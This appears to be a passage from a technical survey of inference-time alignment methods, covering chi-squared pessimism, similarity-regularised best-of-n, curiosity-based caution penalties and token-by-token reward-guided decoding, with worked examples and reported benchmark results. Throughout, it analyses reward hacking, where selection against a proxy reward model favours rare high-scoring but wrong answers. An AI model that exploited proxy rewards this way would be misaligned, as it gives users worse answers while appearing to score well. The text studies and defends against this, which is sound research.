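Setting the strength of any method described so far requires some true rewards. An alternative is to build caution into the selection rule, using only the base model and the reward model. This approach, called pessimism, discounts the proxy reward where it is uncertain. It comes from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets, where a system cannot try out an uncertain action before relying on it.

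The main difficulty is knowing where the proxy reward is uncertain. Chi-squared reweighting is pessimistic about the proxy reward of rare answers and limits how far selection can raise their probability. A variant of best-of-n lowers the score of any answer that is unlike the others in the sample. A third method, called caution, lowers the score of any answer for which a small auxiliary network fails to predict the reward model's internal features.

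### Why rare answers are the danger

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the quality of a reward model by its mean squared error on the base model's answers to a prompt:

ε² = Σ p(y|x) (r(x,y) − r*(x,y))².

Here r* is the true reward, and both rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum R.

A small ε² does not rule out large errors on rare answers. If ε² is 0.01, the reward model could be off by 0.1 on every answer, or off by 1 on one answer in a hundred and exactly right on the rest. In the second case, selecting for high scores can make those rare answers the usual output.

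How much harm this can do depends on how far the reweighted distribution q has moved towards rare answers. The coverage coefficient measures this:

κ(q) = Σ q(y|x)² / p(y|x).

The coefficient κ(q) is the average factor by which reweighting multiplies an answer's probability, taken over answers drawn from q. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same factor, so rare answers affect it much less. In the four-answer example, always returning the good answer C gives a coefficient of 5.3 and a KL divergence of 1.66 nats, while always returning the hack D gives 100 and 4.61 nats. In the convention Huang and colleagues use, the chi-squared divergence is (κ(q) − 1)/2.

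The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two quantities. The reward model's average error on answers drawn from q is at most √(κ(q) ε²), so

expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − √(κ(q) ε²).

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a loss of this order in every case. For any selection method and any number K from 16 up to the largest possible coverage coefficient, there is a combination of true reward, reward model and target distribution for which the method's true reward falls short of the target's by at least ¼√(Kε²). In this combination, the reward model has a mean squared error of at most ε² and the target has a coverage coefficient of at most K. More computation does not help, because many different true rewards are consistent with the same proxy scores and the same ε².

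Best-of-n can miss this limit by a wide margin. It multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n, so its coverage coefficient is at most n and its answers are overrated by at most √n × ε on average. A small n keeps that error down, but it also makes a good answer less likely to be in the sample. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound on the shortfall is

R κ/n + √n × ε,

where κ is the coefficient of the target distribution. The best n grows as ε^(−2/3), and the shortfall at that n is proportional to ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the best possible method. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 against 0.001. Huang and colleagues also show that for every n there is a case in which best-of-n really does this badly.

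These worst cases occur only when the target raises some answers' probabilities far more than others'. On questions where an answer is either right or wrong, the natural target is the base model restricted to correct answers, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then close to optimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) re-examines whether the theory gives a good reason to abandon best-of-n in practice, which is still under discussion.

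### The chi-squared rule

The inequality above gives a floor under the true reward, so one cautious strategy is to make that floor as high as possible. The square root is awkward to work with, but for any positive number γ,

√(κ(q) ε²) ≤ (γ/2) κ(q) + ε²/(2γ).

The last term does not depend on q. For a given γ, the floor is therefore highest when q maximises

E_q(r) − (γ/2) κ(q).

This has the same form as the tilting objective, with a chi-squared penalty in place of the KL penalty. To solve it, set the derivative with respect to each q(y|x) equal to a constant λ, which ensures that the probabilities add up to 1. For every answer with a positive probability, r − γq/p = λ. Where this would make q negative, the answer gets zero probability instead. The result is

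q(y|x) = p(y|x) × max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/γ).

Huang and colleagues use the symbol β for γ, and a large γ means weak reweighting. The rule removes answers that score below λ and multiplies the probability of the others by an amount that grows linearly with their score, whereas tilting multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the score. The table compares the two on the four-answer example.

| | λ | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | True reward |
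|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 1.78 | 0.58 |
| Chi-squared, γ = 1 | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 1.42 | 0.66 |
| Chi-squared, γ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 1.81 | 0.74 |
| Chi-squared, γ = 0.22 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 2.27 | 0.78 |
| Chi-squared, γ = 0.1 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 2.48 | 0.68 |
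| Chi-squared, γ = 0.01 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 0 |

At γ = 0.5, the chi-squared rule has about the same proxy reward as tilting at β = 1, but it gives the hack 7% of the probability instead of 17%, and its true reward is 0.74 instead of 0.58. Tilting turns D's two-point lead over C into a factor of e², or 7.4, in D's favour, while the chi-squared rule turns it into a factor of 2.3.

The table also shows that the rule still requires choosing a strength. True reward peaks at γ = 0.22, falls below the base model's when γ is under about 0.05, and is zero at γ = 0.02 or less, because only the hack is left. At its best, the rule does about as well as best-of-10, which also has a true reward of 0.78.

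It also doesn't protect against enormous scores. If D scored 400 instead of 4, D would get all the probability at γ = 0.5. The theory rules this out by assuming a known maximum reward, so an operator whose reward model has no upper limit would have to cap or rescale its scores first.

### Sampling from the rule

Huang and colleagues call their algorithm InferenceTimePessimism. It approximates the chi-squared rule using only samples and their scores:

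1. Draw n answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/γ) over the n answers is 1. To do this, sort the scores and begin by keeping every answer, which makes λ the average score minus γ. If λ is at or above the lowest score kept, drop the answers with that score and recompute λ from the rest. Repeat until λ is below every remaining score.
3. Go through the answers in order and accept each with probability max(0, r − λ)/(R − λ). Return the first one accepted.

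The theoretical version of the algorithm uses a fresh batch of answers in the third step, but Huang and colleagues reused the first batch in their experiments. If the algorithm accepts no answer, the theoretical version returns one more draw from the base model, and the experimental version uses best-of-n.

In the example with exact probabilities, γ = 0.5 and R = 4, keeping all four answers gives λ = 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. This is above A's score of 0, so the search drops A, which gives λ = (0.72 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.44. That is below B's score of 1, so the search stops. The third step accepts B 16% of the time, C 44% of the time and D always, and takes about seven draws on average to accept an answer. An exact sample from the tilt at β = 1 took about 17 draws.

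For real models, the difference in the number of draws needed can be much larger. With the chi-squared rule, the number grows roughly as R/γ, because the rule never multiplies an answer's probability by more than 1 + R/γ. With tilting by the same kind of rejection sampling, it can grow as exp(βR).

### What happens as n grows

Best-of-n uses one number, n, to control both how much computation it does and how strongly it selects. The chi-squared algorithm controls selection strength separately, through γ, so when γ is fixed, a larger n only brings the output distribution closer to a fixed target.

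A few lines show how good that distribution is. Let t be any target distribution. Its true reward exceeds its proxy reward by at most √(κ(t) ε²). The chi-squared rule maximises proxy reward minus (γ/2)κ, so it does at least as well as t on that measure, and its true reward is at most ε²/(2γ) below the measure. Putting these together, the rule's true reward falls short of the target's by at most

√(κ(t) ε²) + (γ/2) κ(t) + ε²/(2γ).

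Setting γ to ε/√κ(t) makes this bound 2√(κ(t) ε²), which is within a factor of eight of the lower bound for any method. Huang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the sampling algorithm, without tracking the constants. Their bound holds for every n above about (R/γ) log(R/(γε)) and does not get worse as n increases.

True reward can still decline as n grows if the algorithm beats the bound at a small n and then settles closer to it. Soft best-of-n with a fixed β also settles on a fixed distribution, the tilt, but for some combinations of base model and reward model, no choice of β gives the tilt a guarantee on true reward as strong as the one above.

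The ideal γ depends on ε and on the coverage of the target, and an operator needs some true rewards to know either. The four-answer example illustrates how useful the formula would be if both were known. With proxy rewards divided by 4, ε² is 0.12, and the formula with C as the target gives a γ of 0.61 on the original scale. The true reward at that setting is 0.73, close to the maximum of 0.78. However, the shortfall is only guaranteed to be at most 1.6, which is uninformative when the best true reward is 0.9.

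### Results on mathematics questions

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 512 harder problems from MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They drew about 20,000 answers per question from small open models and resampled from these to simulate different values of n. The four reward models had between 1.4 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single draw, with at most 8,192 answers per question.

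| Base model and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, chi-squared | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Llama-3-3B, chi-squared | +5.2 | +14.4 | +27.5 | +29.7 |
| Llama-3-3B, best-of-n | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |
| Mistral-7B, chi-squared | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |
| Mistral-7B, best-of-n | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |

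With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-n at this size did worse than a single draw, while the chi-squared rule did slightly better than one. The largest reversal was on MATH with Mistral-7B, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 20% and the chi-squared rule raised it by 10%. Across the eleven combinations of task and base model tested with OASST, the chi-squared rule scored higher than best-of-n in ten and tied in the other. In three, it was still slightly worse than a single draw, but within the margin of error.

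The chi-squared rule helped less when the reward model was better. With ArmoRM on GSM8K, it did worse than best-of-n for every base model, and for Mistral-7B its improvement was about 10 points smaller. Huang and colleagues offer an explanation based on one GSM8K problem, where ArmoRM gave its highest scores to correct answers. With enough samples, best-of-n would always be right on that problem, so any restraint could only hurt. This is the favourable case in the analysis by Yano and colleagues, where correct answers have the longer tail.

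The comparison also favours the chi-squared rule, because the table reports that rule at its best γ but best-of-n at a fixed, very large n. When Huang and colleagues tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to the tasks, since best-of-n should be close to optimal where answers are either right or wrong. They expect a bigger difference on tasks such as judging whole proofs, which they did not test. A small trial on open-ended instructions, with a language model as judge, was too noisy to show a difference between the methods.

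In the experiments, a fixed γ made a large n much safer. With the chi-squared rule, accuracy stayed nearly flat or rose as n grew, and over-optimisation was milder than with best-of-n across a range of γ. Avoiding over-optimisation completely still usually required tuning.

### Favouring answers that resemble the rest

The chi-squared rule treats two answers with the same score alike, even if one is an ordinary solution and the other bizarre. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of telling such answers apart.

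The first is KL-regularised best-of-n. Always returning a particular answer y has a KL divergence of −log p(y|x) from the base model, so subtracting this divergence with weight w means returning the sampled answer that maximises

r(x,y) + w log p(y|x).

This is the hard version of the sharpened and tilted rule from the previous section, with w = (α − 1)/β. It works very well in the four-answer example, where any w between 1.03 and 2.06 makes it return C whenever C is in the sample, and D only if every answer drawn is D.

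On real text, Jinnai and colleagues found that it improved only marginally on best-of-n. One reason is that the example treats C as a single text with a probability of 0.19, while a real model spreads that probability over a huge number of differently worded texts. "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." count as two unrelated outputs. The probability of an exact wording is therefore a poor measure of how common that kind of answer is, and it depends heavily on length.

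For one prompt about actors who started on Broadway, the divergences of 128 sampled answers ranged from 627 to 5,870, with a standard deviation of 1,039. Because the divergences vary so much, a w of only 0.001 shifts scores by about a point, and much larger values of w leave the reward with almost no influence. The average divergence of 1,854 is also strangely high. The answers were at most 256 tokens long, so it implies that the model gave its own typical token a probability below one in a thousand. An error in calculating the divergences may explain part of the method's weak performance.

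Their second method, MBR-BoN, measures similarity in meaning instead of probability. It returns the answer that maximises

r(x,y) + w × (1/n) Σ U(y,y′),

where the sum runs over the n sampled answers and U is the similarity between two of them. Jinnai and colleagues computed U with a network that turns each text into a vector, taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. At w = 0 the method is ordinary best-of-n. As w grows, it moves towards minimum Bayes risk decoding, a technique from machine translation that returns the most central answer in the sample.

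The penalty is in effect a distance from the base model. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how much probability must move to turn one distribution into another, with each move weighted by the dissimilarity between the old and new answers. Turning the sample into a distribution that always returns y means moving every answer's share to y, so the distance is the average dissimilarity between y and the sample.

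The penalty protects against a hack when good answers resemble one another and the hack looks different, but it also penalises good answers that are unusual. Suppose, in the four-answer example, that A, B and C all have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and only 0.2 to D. In a large sample, C then has an average similarity of 0.83 and D of 0.21, and the method returns C for any w between about 3 and 32. But if the four answers have nothing in common, each is similar only to its own copies. C's average similarity is then 0.19, which is too low for the method to return C at any w. It returns D when w is below 8.2 and the mediocre answer A when w is above that.

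### How well similarity worked

Jinnai and colleagues used two small open models, Mistral-7B and Dolly-3B, on instructions from AlpacaFarm and on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of an Anthropic preference dataset. They used three older reward models as proxies and a stronger one, Eurus, as the true reward. On AlpacaFarm, the proxies' rankings of answers agreed only loosely with Eurus's (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40).

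MBR-BoN had a lower proxy reward than best-of-n and a higher true reward in most settings, with up to 128 answers per prompt. The benefit was largest for the least reliable proxies. When the proxy and the true reward were two closely related models with a rank correlation of 0.66, the best w was close to zero and the method had little or no advantage. It also had no clear advantage over best-of-n with a proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons without label noise. All quality judgements in these tests came from models, not people.

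Jinnai and colleagues used true rewards to choose w, picking the value for each proxy and dataset that did best according to Eurus on 1,000 separate prompts. The chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 20, so a value that suited one proxy could be useless for another. For the OASST proxy, the best value was always 20, the largest they tried, which suggests that an even larger one might have done better. But the tuning needed very little data. MBR-BoN still outperformed best-of-n when they tuned w on only 10 prompts.

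The work of comparing every pair of answers grows with the square of the number of answers. There are 8,128 pairs for 128 answers and about 34 million for 8,192. In the reported timings, generating 128 answers took 134 seconds and comparing them took 2, so the comparisons added little time. If generation time grew in proportion to the number of answers and comparison time grew with its square, the two would be about equal at 8,600 answers.

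With cosine similarity, however, the pairwise comparisons are unnecessary. The average cosine between one answer and all the others equals the dot product of its vector, scaled to length 1, with the average of all the scaled vectors. Once that average is computed, a single pass over the answers is enough. Other similarity measures lack this shortcut, though Jinnai and colleagues cite several approximations that run in linear time.

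### Caution

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) look for uncertainty inside the reward model. They adapt curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that gives a system a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The system trains a small network to predict some features of each situation it meets, and a large prediction error means the situation is new. Yu and colleagues use this error as a penalty instead of a bonus.

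It works in three steps:

1. Take the output of one of the reward model's inner layers as the target, T(x,y). This is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the answer.
2. Have the base model answer a set of ordinary prompts, and train a smaller network, P(x,y), to predict the target on those answers. No one needs to label them as good or bad.
3. When selecting an answer, return the one with the highest value of r(x,y) − w‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖².

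If the answer resembles the training answers, the prediction should be accurate and the penalty small. An unusual answer should produce a large prediction error and therefore a large penalty, regardless of its proxy reward. The extra computation per answer is about the same as for scoring it with the reward model.

Predictors with the reward model's full architecture fitted the target about twice as closely as lightweight ones, but led to lower accuracy on GSM8K, between 78.4% and 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues think the larger networks also learned to predict the features of unfamiliar answers, which made them worse at flagging those answers. The choice of target also affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialised network, a common choice in curiosity research, accuracy with 512 answers never exceeded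 74.9%.

### What caution achieved

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems, then tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at the best n and at n = 512.

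| | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Adding the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers from 71.5% to 81.1%. The gain over best-of-n at its best n was 3.3 points, which is larger than the chi-squared rule's usual gain over a well-tuned best-of-n.

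Most of this gain came from the penalty and very little from the reward. Selecting the most predictable answer, without any reward model score, already reached 80.3%. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone beat the combination, so the reward model made the results worse and the penalty only partly offset this.

The tests of different weights on GSM8K support the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues first rescaled the reward and the penalty to have the same variance. The weight in their table is the penalty's share of the total, from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone), and not the w in the formula. The best share was 0.8, which gives the penalty four times the weight of the reward. Shares from 0.6 to 1 all gave between 79.8% and 81.0% accuracy at n = 512, so the exact choice within that range made little difference on this task. But the best share on the other two benchmarks was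 1, and an operator could not have known that without checking some answers.

### Is it catching hacks or formatting errors?

The scores on the two harder benchmarks are suspiciously low. The best result on MATH-500 was 13.6%, whereas Mittal and colleagues measured 38.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on the same benchmark without any selection. At n = 512, the reward model alone scored 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of that benchmark's tasks offer only a few options, so random guessing would score much higher. Poor selection by the reward model is therefore unlikely to explain the result on its own.

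More likely, the grader could not find an answer in the required form. In the examples that Yu and colleagues print, the prompt requires the model to finish with four hash signs and a number. A response that reaches the right answer but ends with an ordinary sentence might count as wrong. Answers to MATH problems are often fractions or algebraic expressions, which fit this format badly.

The paper's case study supports this reading. It compares two responses, each from a pool of 1,000. One, a long solution to a problem about laundry, reaches the wrong answer and omits the final line with the hash signs. The reward model ranked it first, but the penalty dropped it to 996th. The other, a short solution to a problem about hamsters and guinea pigs, is correct and ends in the required format. The penalty raised it from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say the laundry response probably looked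 unfamiliar because it broke the formatting rule.

The laundry solution also makes a real mistake by halving the wrong person's load, but nothing in the case study suggests that the penalty responded to it. A predictor trained on thousands of answers that end in the same way could easily learn to flag answers that end differently, and formatting alone would then raise the measured accuracy on all three benchmarks.

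Ignoring formatting instructions is a failure, and choosing verbose answers that ignore them is a form of reward hacking. But an operator can fix this more easily by discarding every answer without the required last line before running best-of-n. Comparing caution with that filter, or regrading the selected answers with a more flexible parser, would show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning. Until then, the increase from 71.5% to 81.1% is good evidence that caution avoids unusual answers, but weaker evidence that it detects wrong ones.

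### Worst cases and typical cases

Yu and colleagues describe the chi-squared approach as "overly conservative". They argue that a limit on the whole distribution holds back every unusual answer equally, including those that are unusual because they are better. They want to penalise only the answers on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, so this is partly a disagreement among collaborators.

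The published results give the complaint some support. The chi-squared rule did worse than best-of-n with the strongest reward model on GSM8K, and it rarely did better than best-of-n with a well-tuned n. However, the main tables in *From Curiosity to Caution* do not include the chi-squared rule, so it can only be compared with caution across papers. Both papers report GSM8K results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an OASST reward model. The chi-squared rule's accuracy was 10% higher than that of best-of-n at n = 8,192, and caution's was 13% higher at n = 512. The prompts and sample sizes differ, so these figures do not establish which method is better.

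The theoretical guarantees apply to different problems. Huang and colleagues assume only that the reward model's mean squared error is at most ε², and their bound holds however the errors are distributed. No method can do much better in that setting, because the lower bound applies to all of them. But methods in that setting can use only samples, their probabilities and their scores. Caution also uses the reward model's internal features, which may indicate where its errors are.

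The proof for caution assumes much more. It treats each answer as a vector of normally distributed features and both rewards as linear functions of those features. It also assumes that the reward model is exactly right in some directions and can be wrong only in the others, where the penalty applies. Under suitable conditions, caution's shortfall from the best answer in the sample becomes negligible as a share of that answer's reward, while best-of-n keeps losing a fixed share.

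This setting is an idealised version of the independent noise discussed earlier, and the true reward of best-of-n never falls in it as n grows. The theorem therefore shows that caution can recover gains that best-of-n misses, but it does not cover the decline that the experiments were meant to prevent. Yu and colleagues present the theorem as a proof of concept.

None of these methods helps when the hack is common. Suppose, in a variant of the previous section's example, that D is a popular misconception that makes up half of the base model's answers. The chi-squared rule would raise D's probability further because D has the highest score. MBR-BoN would score it as similar to half of the sample, and Caution would penalise it only slightly because it is familiar. In Huang and colleagues' theory, this case has a large ε², which makes the bound too weak to rule anything out. An operator can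 detect such a hack only by checking some of the base model's ordinary answers against the truth.

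## What changes when outputs are reweighted token by token?

The methods described so far choose among complete answers. Token-by-token reweighting instead steers a single answer while the model is writing it, so it can reach answers that would almost never appear in a pool of complete ones. It needs the base model's next-token probabilities and some way to judge unfinished text.

### The value of an unfinished answer

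Tilting whole answers already determines what each token's probability should be. Let V(s) be the average of exp(βr) over the answers that the base model would produce if it continued from the partial text s. Under the tilted distribution, the answers that begin with s have a total probability of p(s) V(s) / C. Dividing the total for s followed by a token t by the total for s gives

π_β(t|s) = p(t|s) × V(st) / V(s).

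V is called a value function, a term from reinforcement learning. The ratio is above 1 if adding t raises the expected value of exp(βr) for the finished answer. Multiplying the ratios for a whole answer cancels everything except exp(βr)/C, where C is the value of the empty text. Sampling with the exact V therefore gives the same distribution as tilting whole answers, so it leads to the same reward hacking.

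For a finished answer, V is exp(βr). For an unfinished one, it is an average over every possible continuation. Estimating that average by sampling takes a lot of computation. With 20 candidate tokens at each position, 10 trial continuations per candidate and a 500-token answer, the model would have to generate 100,000 continuations. Practical methods use approximations that require less computation.

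### A two-token example

Suppose each answer in the four-answer example is two tokens long. A and D begin with "Yes", and B and C begin with "No". The base model starts with "Yes" 51% of the time. At β = 1, V is 2.05 after "Yes", 4.53 after "No" and 3.27 for the empty text. The exact rule multiplies the probability of "Yes" by 2.05/3.27, which lowers it to 32%, the same as the combined probability of A and D when whole answers are tilted.

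One shortcut is to score the unfinished text with the ordinary reward model and use exp(β × score) in place of V. The shortcut and the exact rule reweight the second token in the same way, because that token completes the answer. Their results for the first token can differ, as the table shows.

| How the method scores the first token | Chance of "Yes" | Chance of C | Chance of D | Expected true reward |
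|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Reward model, both openings score 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Reward model, "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Average reward of the continuations | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

With the shortcut, the true reward falls below the base model's 0.50 in both cases, even though the reward model scores complete answers the same as before.

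*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete answers may give any score to an incomplete one, because the training loss compares only complete answers. A reward model that gives 0 to every unfinished text could fit the preference data perfectly, yet it would provide no guidance until the last token. At least one published method, ARGS, used a reward model trained on complete answers to score incomplete ones.

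Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model on partial texts too, labelling the opening of a preferred answer as preferred. The score then predicts which opening is more likely to lead to a preferred answer. They also prove that sampling with these scores does not reproduce the tilted distribution over whole answers. Instead, each next-token probability is proportional to a ratio of two different tilted distributions, one over texts that include the next token and one over texts that stop just before it.

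### Reward-augmented and controlled decoding

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a small reward model to predict a text's final score before the text is finished. The model is trained to predict a text's label from every prefix, with more weight on longer prefixes. At each position, the method takes the k most likely next tokens, scores the text with each one added, and multiplies each token's probability by exp(β × score). The reward model reads only from left to right, so it can reuse its earlier calculations instead of rereading the whole text for each candidate.

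One test of the method had GPT-2 Large, an old model, continue prompts by up to 20 tokens without toxic language. A separate classifier, the Perspective API, judged the results. Without steering, 25.7% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. With k = 20, this fell to 7.6% at a steering strength of β = 10 and 0.1% at β = 300. Toxicity never rose as β increased, but the text became less natural. Its perplexity under a larger model, which is higher for less predictable text, rose from 12.5 to 20.0 over the same range. Users want more than a low toxicity score, so this could be mild reward hacking that the toxicity figures do not show.

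The reward model also has to split text into tokens the same way as the base model. When Deng and Raffel paired their GPT-2 reward model with LLaMA models, which use a different vocabulary, steering reduced toxicity less. They suspect the mismatch distorted the scores.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a prefix scorer to predict the average reward of the base model's continuations. One version of the scorer learns from the final rewards of sampled answers. Another learns to make each prefix's score equal the average score after one more token. The method then multiplies each next-token probability by exp(β × predicted reward).

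This value averages r, whereas the V in the exact formula averages exp(βr). The difference matters for reward hacking because a rare continuation with a huge score can dominate the average of exp(βr) but barely affect the average of r. In the two-token example at β = 2, D is only 2% of the continuations of "Yes" but supplies 98% of their exact value. The exact rule gives a true reward of 0.25, while the average-reward rule gives 0.79 because it steers away from "Yes" before D becomes possible. This protection depends on the fact that D happens to share its opening with A. If D shared its opening with C instead, the average-reward rule would give a true reward of only 0.27.

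Mudgal and colleagues also describe block-wise decoding, which draws K continuations of M tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats until the answer is complete. If M is the length of the answer, this is best-of-n. Repeated selection can move the outputs far from the base model. Choosing the best of 4 candidates for each 32-token block of a 256-token answer allows a KL divergence of up to 8 × 0.64, or 5.1 nats. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 440 complete answers to move that far.

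In one test, the reward was answer length, which was also the true objective, so reward hacking was impossible. Block-wise decoding with 6 candidates did about as well as best-of-50. When the proxy was a learned model of helpfulness and harmlessness, and a larger language model judged the answers, token-wise decoding brought little improvement. Block-wise decoding improved the answers substantially but did not match best-of-n. Larger blocks, up to the 32 tokens tested, gave better results at a given KL divergence.

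On complete answers in the test set, the prefix scorers agreed with human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they learned from. A prefix scorer therefore approximates a reward model that is itself only a proxy for human preferences, and it adds errors of its own. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because they saw signs of overfitting beyond that, so their results give little evidence of how badly the method fails at higher divergences.

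### Small errors add up

A scorer used hundreds of times in one answer can do damage even if each error is small. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and a reward that rules out any text containing *c*. Token-by-token reweighting with the exact value function gives *a* and *b* equal probability. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, the method writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

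In a text of 10 letters, hardly anyone would notice the difference. In a text of 1,000 letters, the expected number of a's rises from 500 to 524, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. The KL divergence from the correct distribution grows in proportion to length and reaches 1.1 nats at 1,000 letters.

Timing errors can be worse. If the scorer recognises a bad token only after the next one, it gives every candidate token the same score, so the method samples from the unmodified base model. The method cannot go back and replace the bad token once the scorer recognises it.

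Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler delete tokens. From a partial text s, their algorithm, VGB, adds token t with probability proportional to p(t|s) × (estimated value of st), or deletes the last token with probability proportional to the estimated value of s. At each step it has a 50% chance of doing nothing, which the proof requires. If the reward for complete answers is available and the estimated values are always within a fixed factor of the true ones, the distribution of its complete answers approaches the exact tilt. In their analysis, the number of steps grows at least with the square of the answer's length, so a 1,000-token answer could take on the order of a million steps.

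The tests of VGB used small tasks with exact checkers. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. Compared with forward-only sampling, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, while the distribution of data types was about equally accurate with both methods. These results show that backtracking can correct a faulty value function. They do not show that it protects against a faulty reward, because VGB would then sample more closely from the distribution tilted towards that reward.

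### Particle methods

Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, keep many partial answers and shift effort towards the promising ones. Power-SMC, mentioned earlier, does this for sharpening. For tilting, a simple version works as follows:

1. Start K answers and extend each by a token or a block, using the base model.
2. Weight each partial answer by its estimated value divided by its estimated value before the extension.
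3. Draw K partial answers from the pool with probabilities proportional to these weights, so that good ones are copied and poor ones disappear.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete, using exp(βr) as the value of a complete answer, then return one at random.

An error in the estimated value at one step also appears in the denominator of the next weight, so it cancels if the pool is large enough. If the estimated values are all equal and the method resamples only at the end, it is the same as soft best-of-n. Better estimates make a small pool more effective, but the method cannot recover good partial answers that it discards early. As the pool size K grows, the output approaches the tilted distribution, including any hacks that the tilt makes more likely.

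### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, object that particle methods and best-of-n at least double the computation, since both need at least two samples. Their method proposes one next step at a time and accepts it with a probability that depends on its estimated value. Like rejection sampling of whole answers, the method is exact only with an upper bound, in this case on the log of the value, and a loose bound makes it very slow.

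The method replaces the fixed bound with a learned baseline that depends on the partial output so far. The baseline only has to exceed the estimated log-value of the next proposal with probability 1 − δ. A larger δ allows a lower baseline, which saves computation but makes the sampling less accurate. The name comes from the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for the probability of extreme values, which the method uses to set the baseline high enough.

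The theory covers ordinary language models, but Madhow and colleagues tested the method on diffusion models, which turn noise or masked text into an output over many steps. They asked one of these, the language model LLaDA-8B, for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C. The reward was the fraction of the three letters it got right.

| Method | Average reward | Computation relative to no steering |
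|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| Fixed upper bound, β = 10 | 0.92 | 12.6 |
| Learned baseline, β = 10 | 0.92 | 1.6 |

The saving over the fixed bound is large. The advantage over best-of-2 is smaller, and the rewards have overlapping error margins. The test did not measure story quality, so a bad story with the right initials would also have earned full marks.

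Madhow and colleagues also tested steering with a learned reward model on 102 new prompts, all asking for a polite but firm refusal. Steering raised the scores, but they reported only this proxy reward. The experiment therefore shows that the sampler can efficiently increase a learned reward, but not whether the answers improved.

### Over-optimisation during search

The clearest evidence that over-optimisation can occur before an answer is complete comes from search on reasoning problems. A step-level, or process, reward model scores each step of a solution. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), its training labels come either from people or from automatic methods, such as continuing from a step many times and checking the final answers. Automatic labels estimate a value function. Beam search keeps the few partial solutions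 with the highest scores, extends each in several ways, and repeats.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared beam search with best-of-n on problems of different difficulty. Beam search was consistently better on problems of medium difficulty. On the easiest problems, beam search became less accurate as the computation budget grew, but best-of-n did not. This is probably because the base model already solves most easy problems, so stronger search has little to gain and more opportunity to exploit the scorer's errors.

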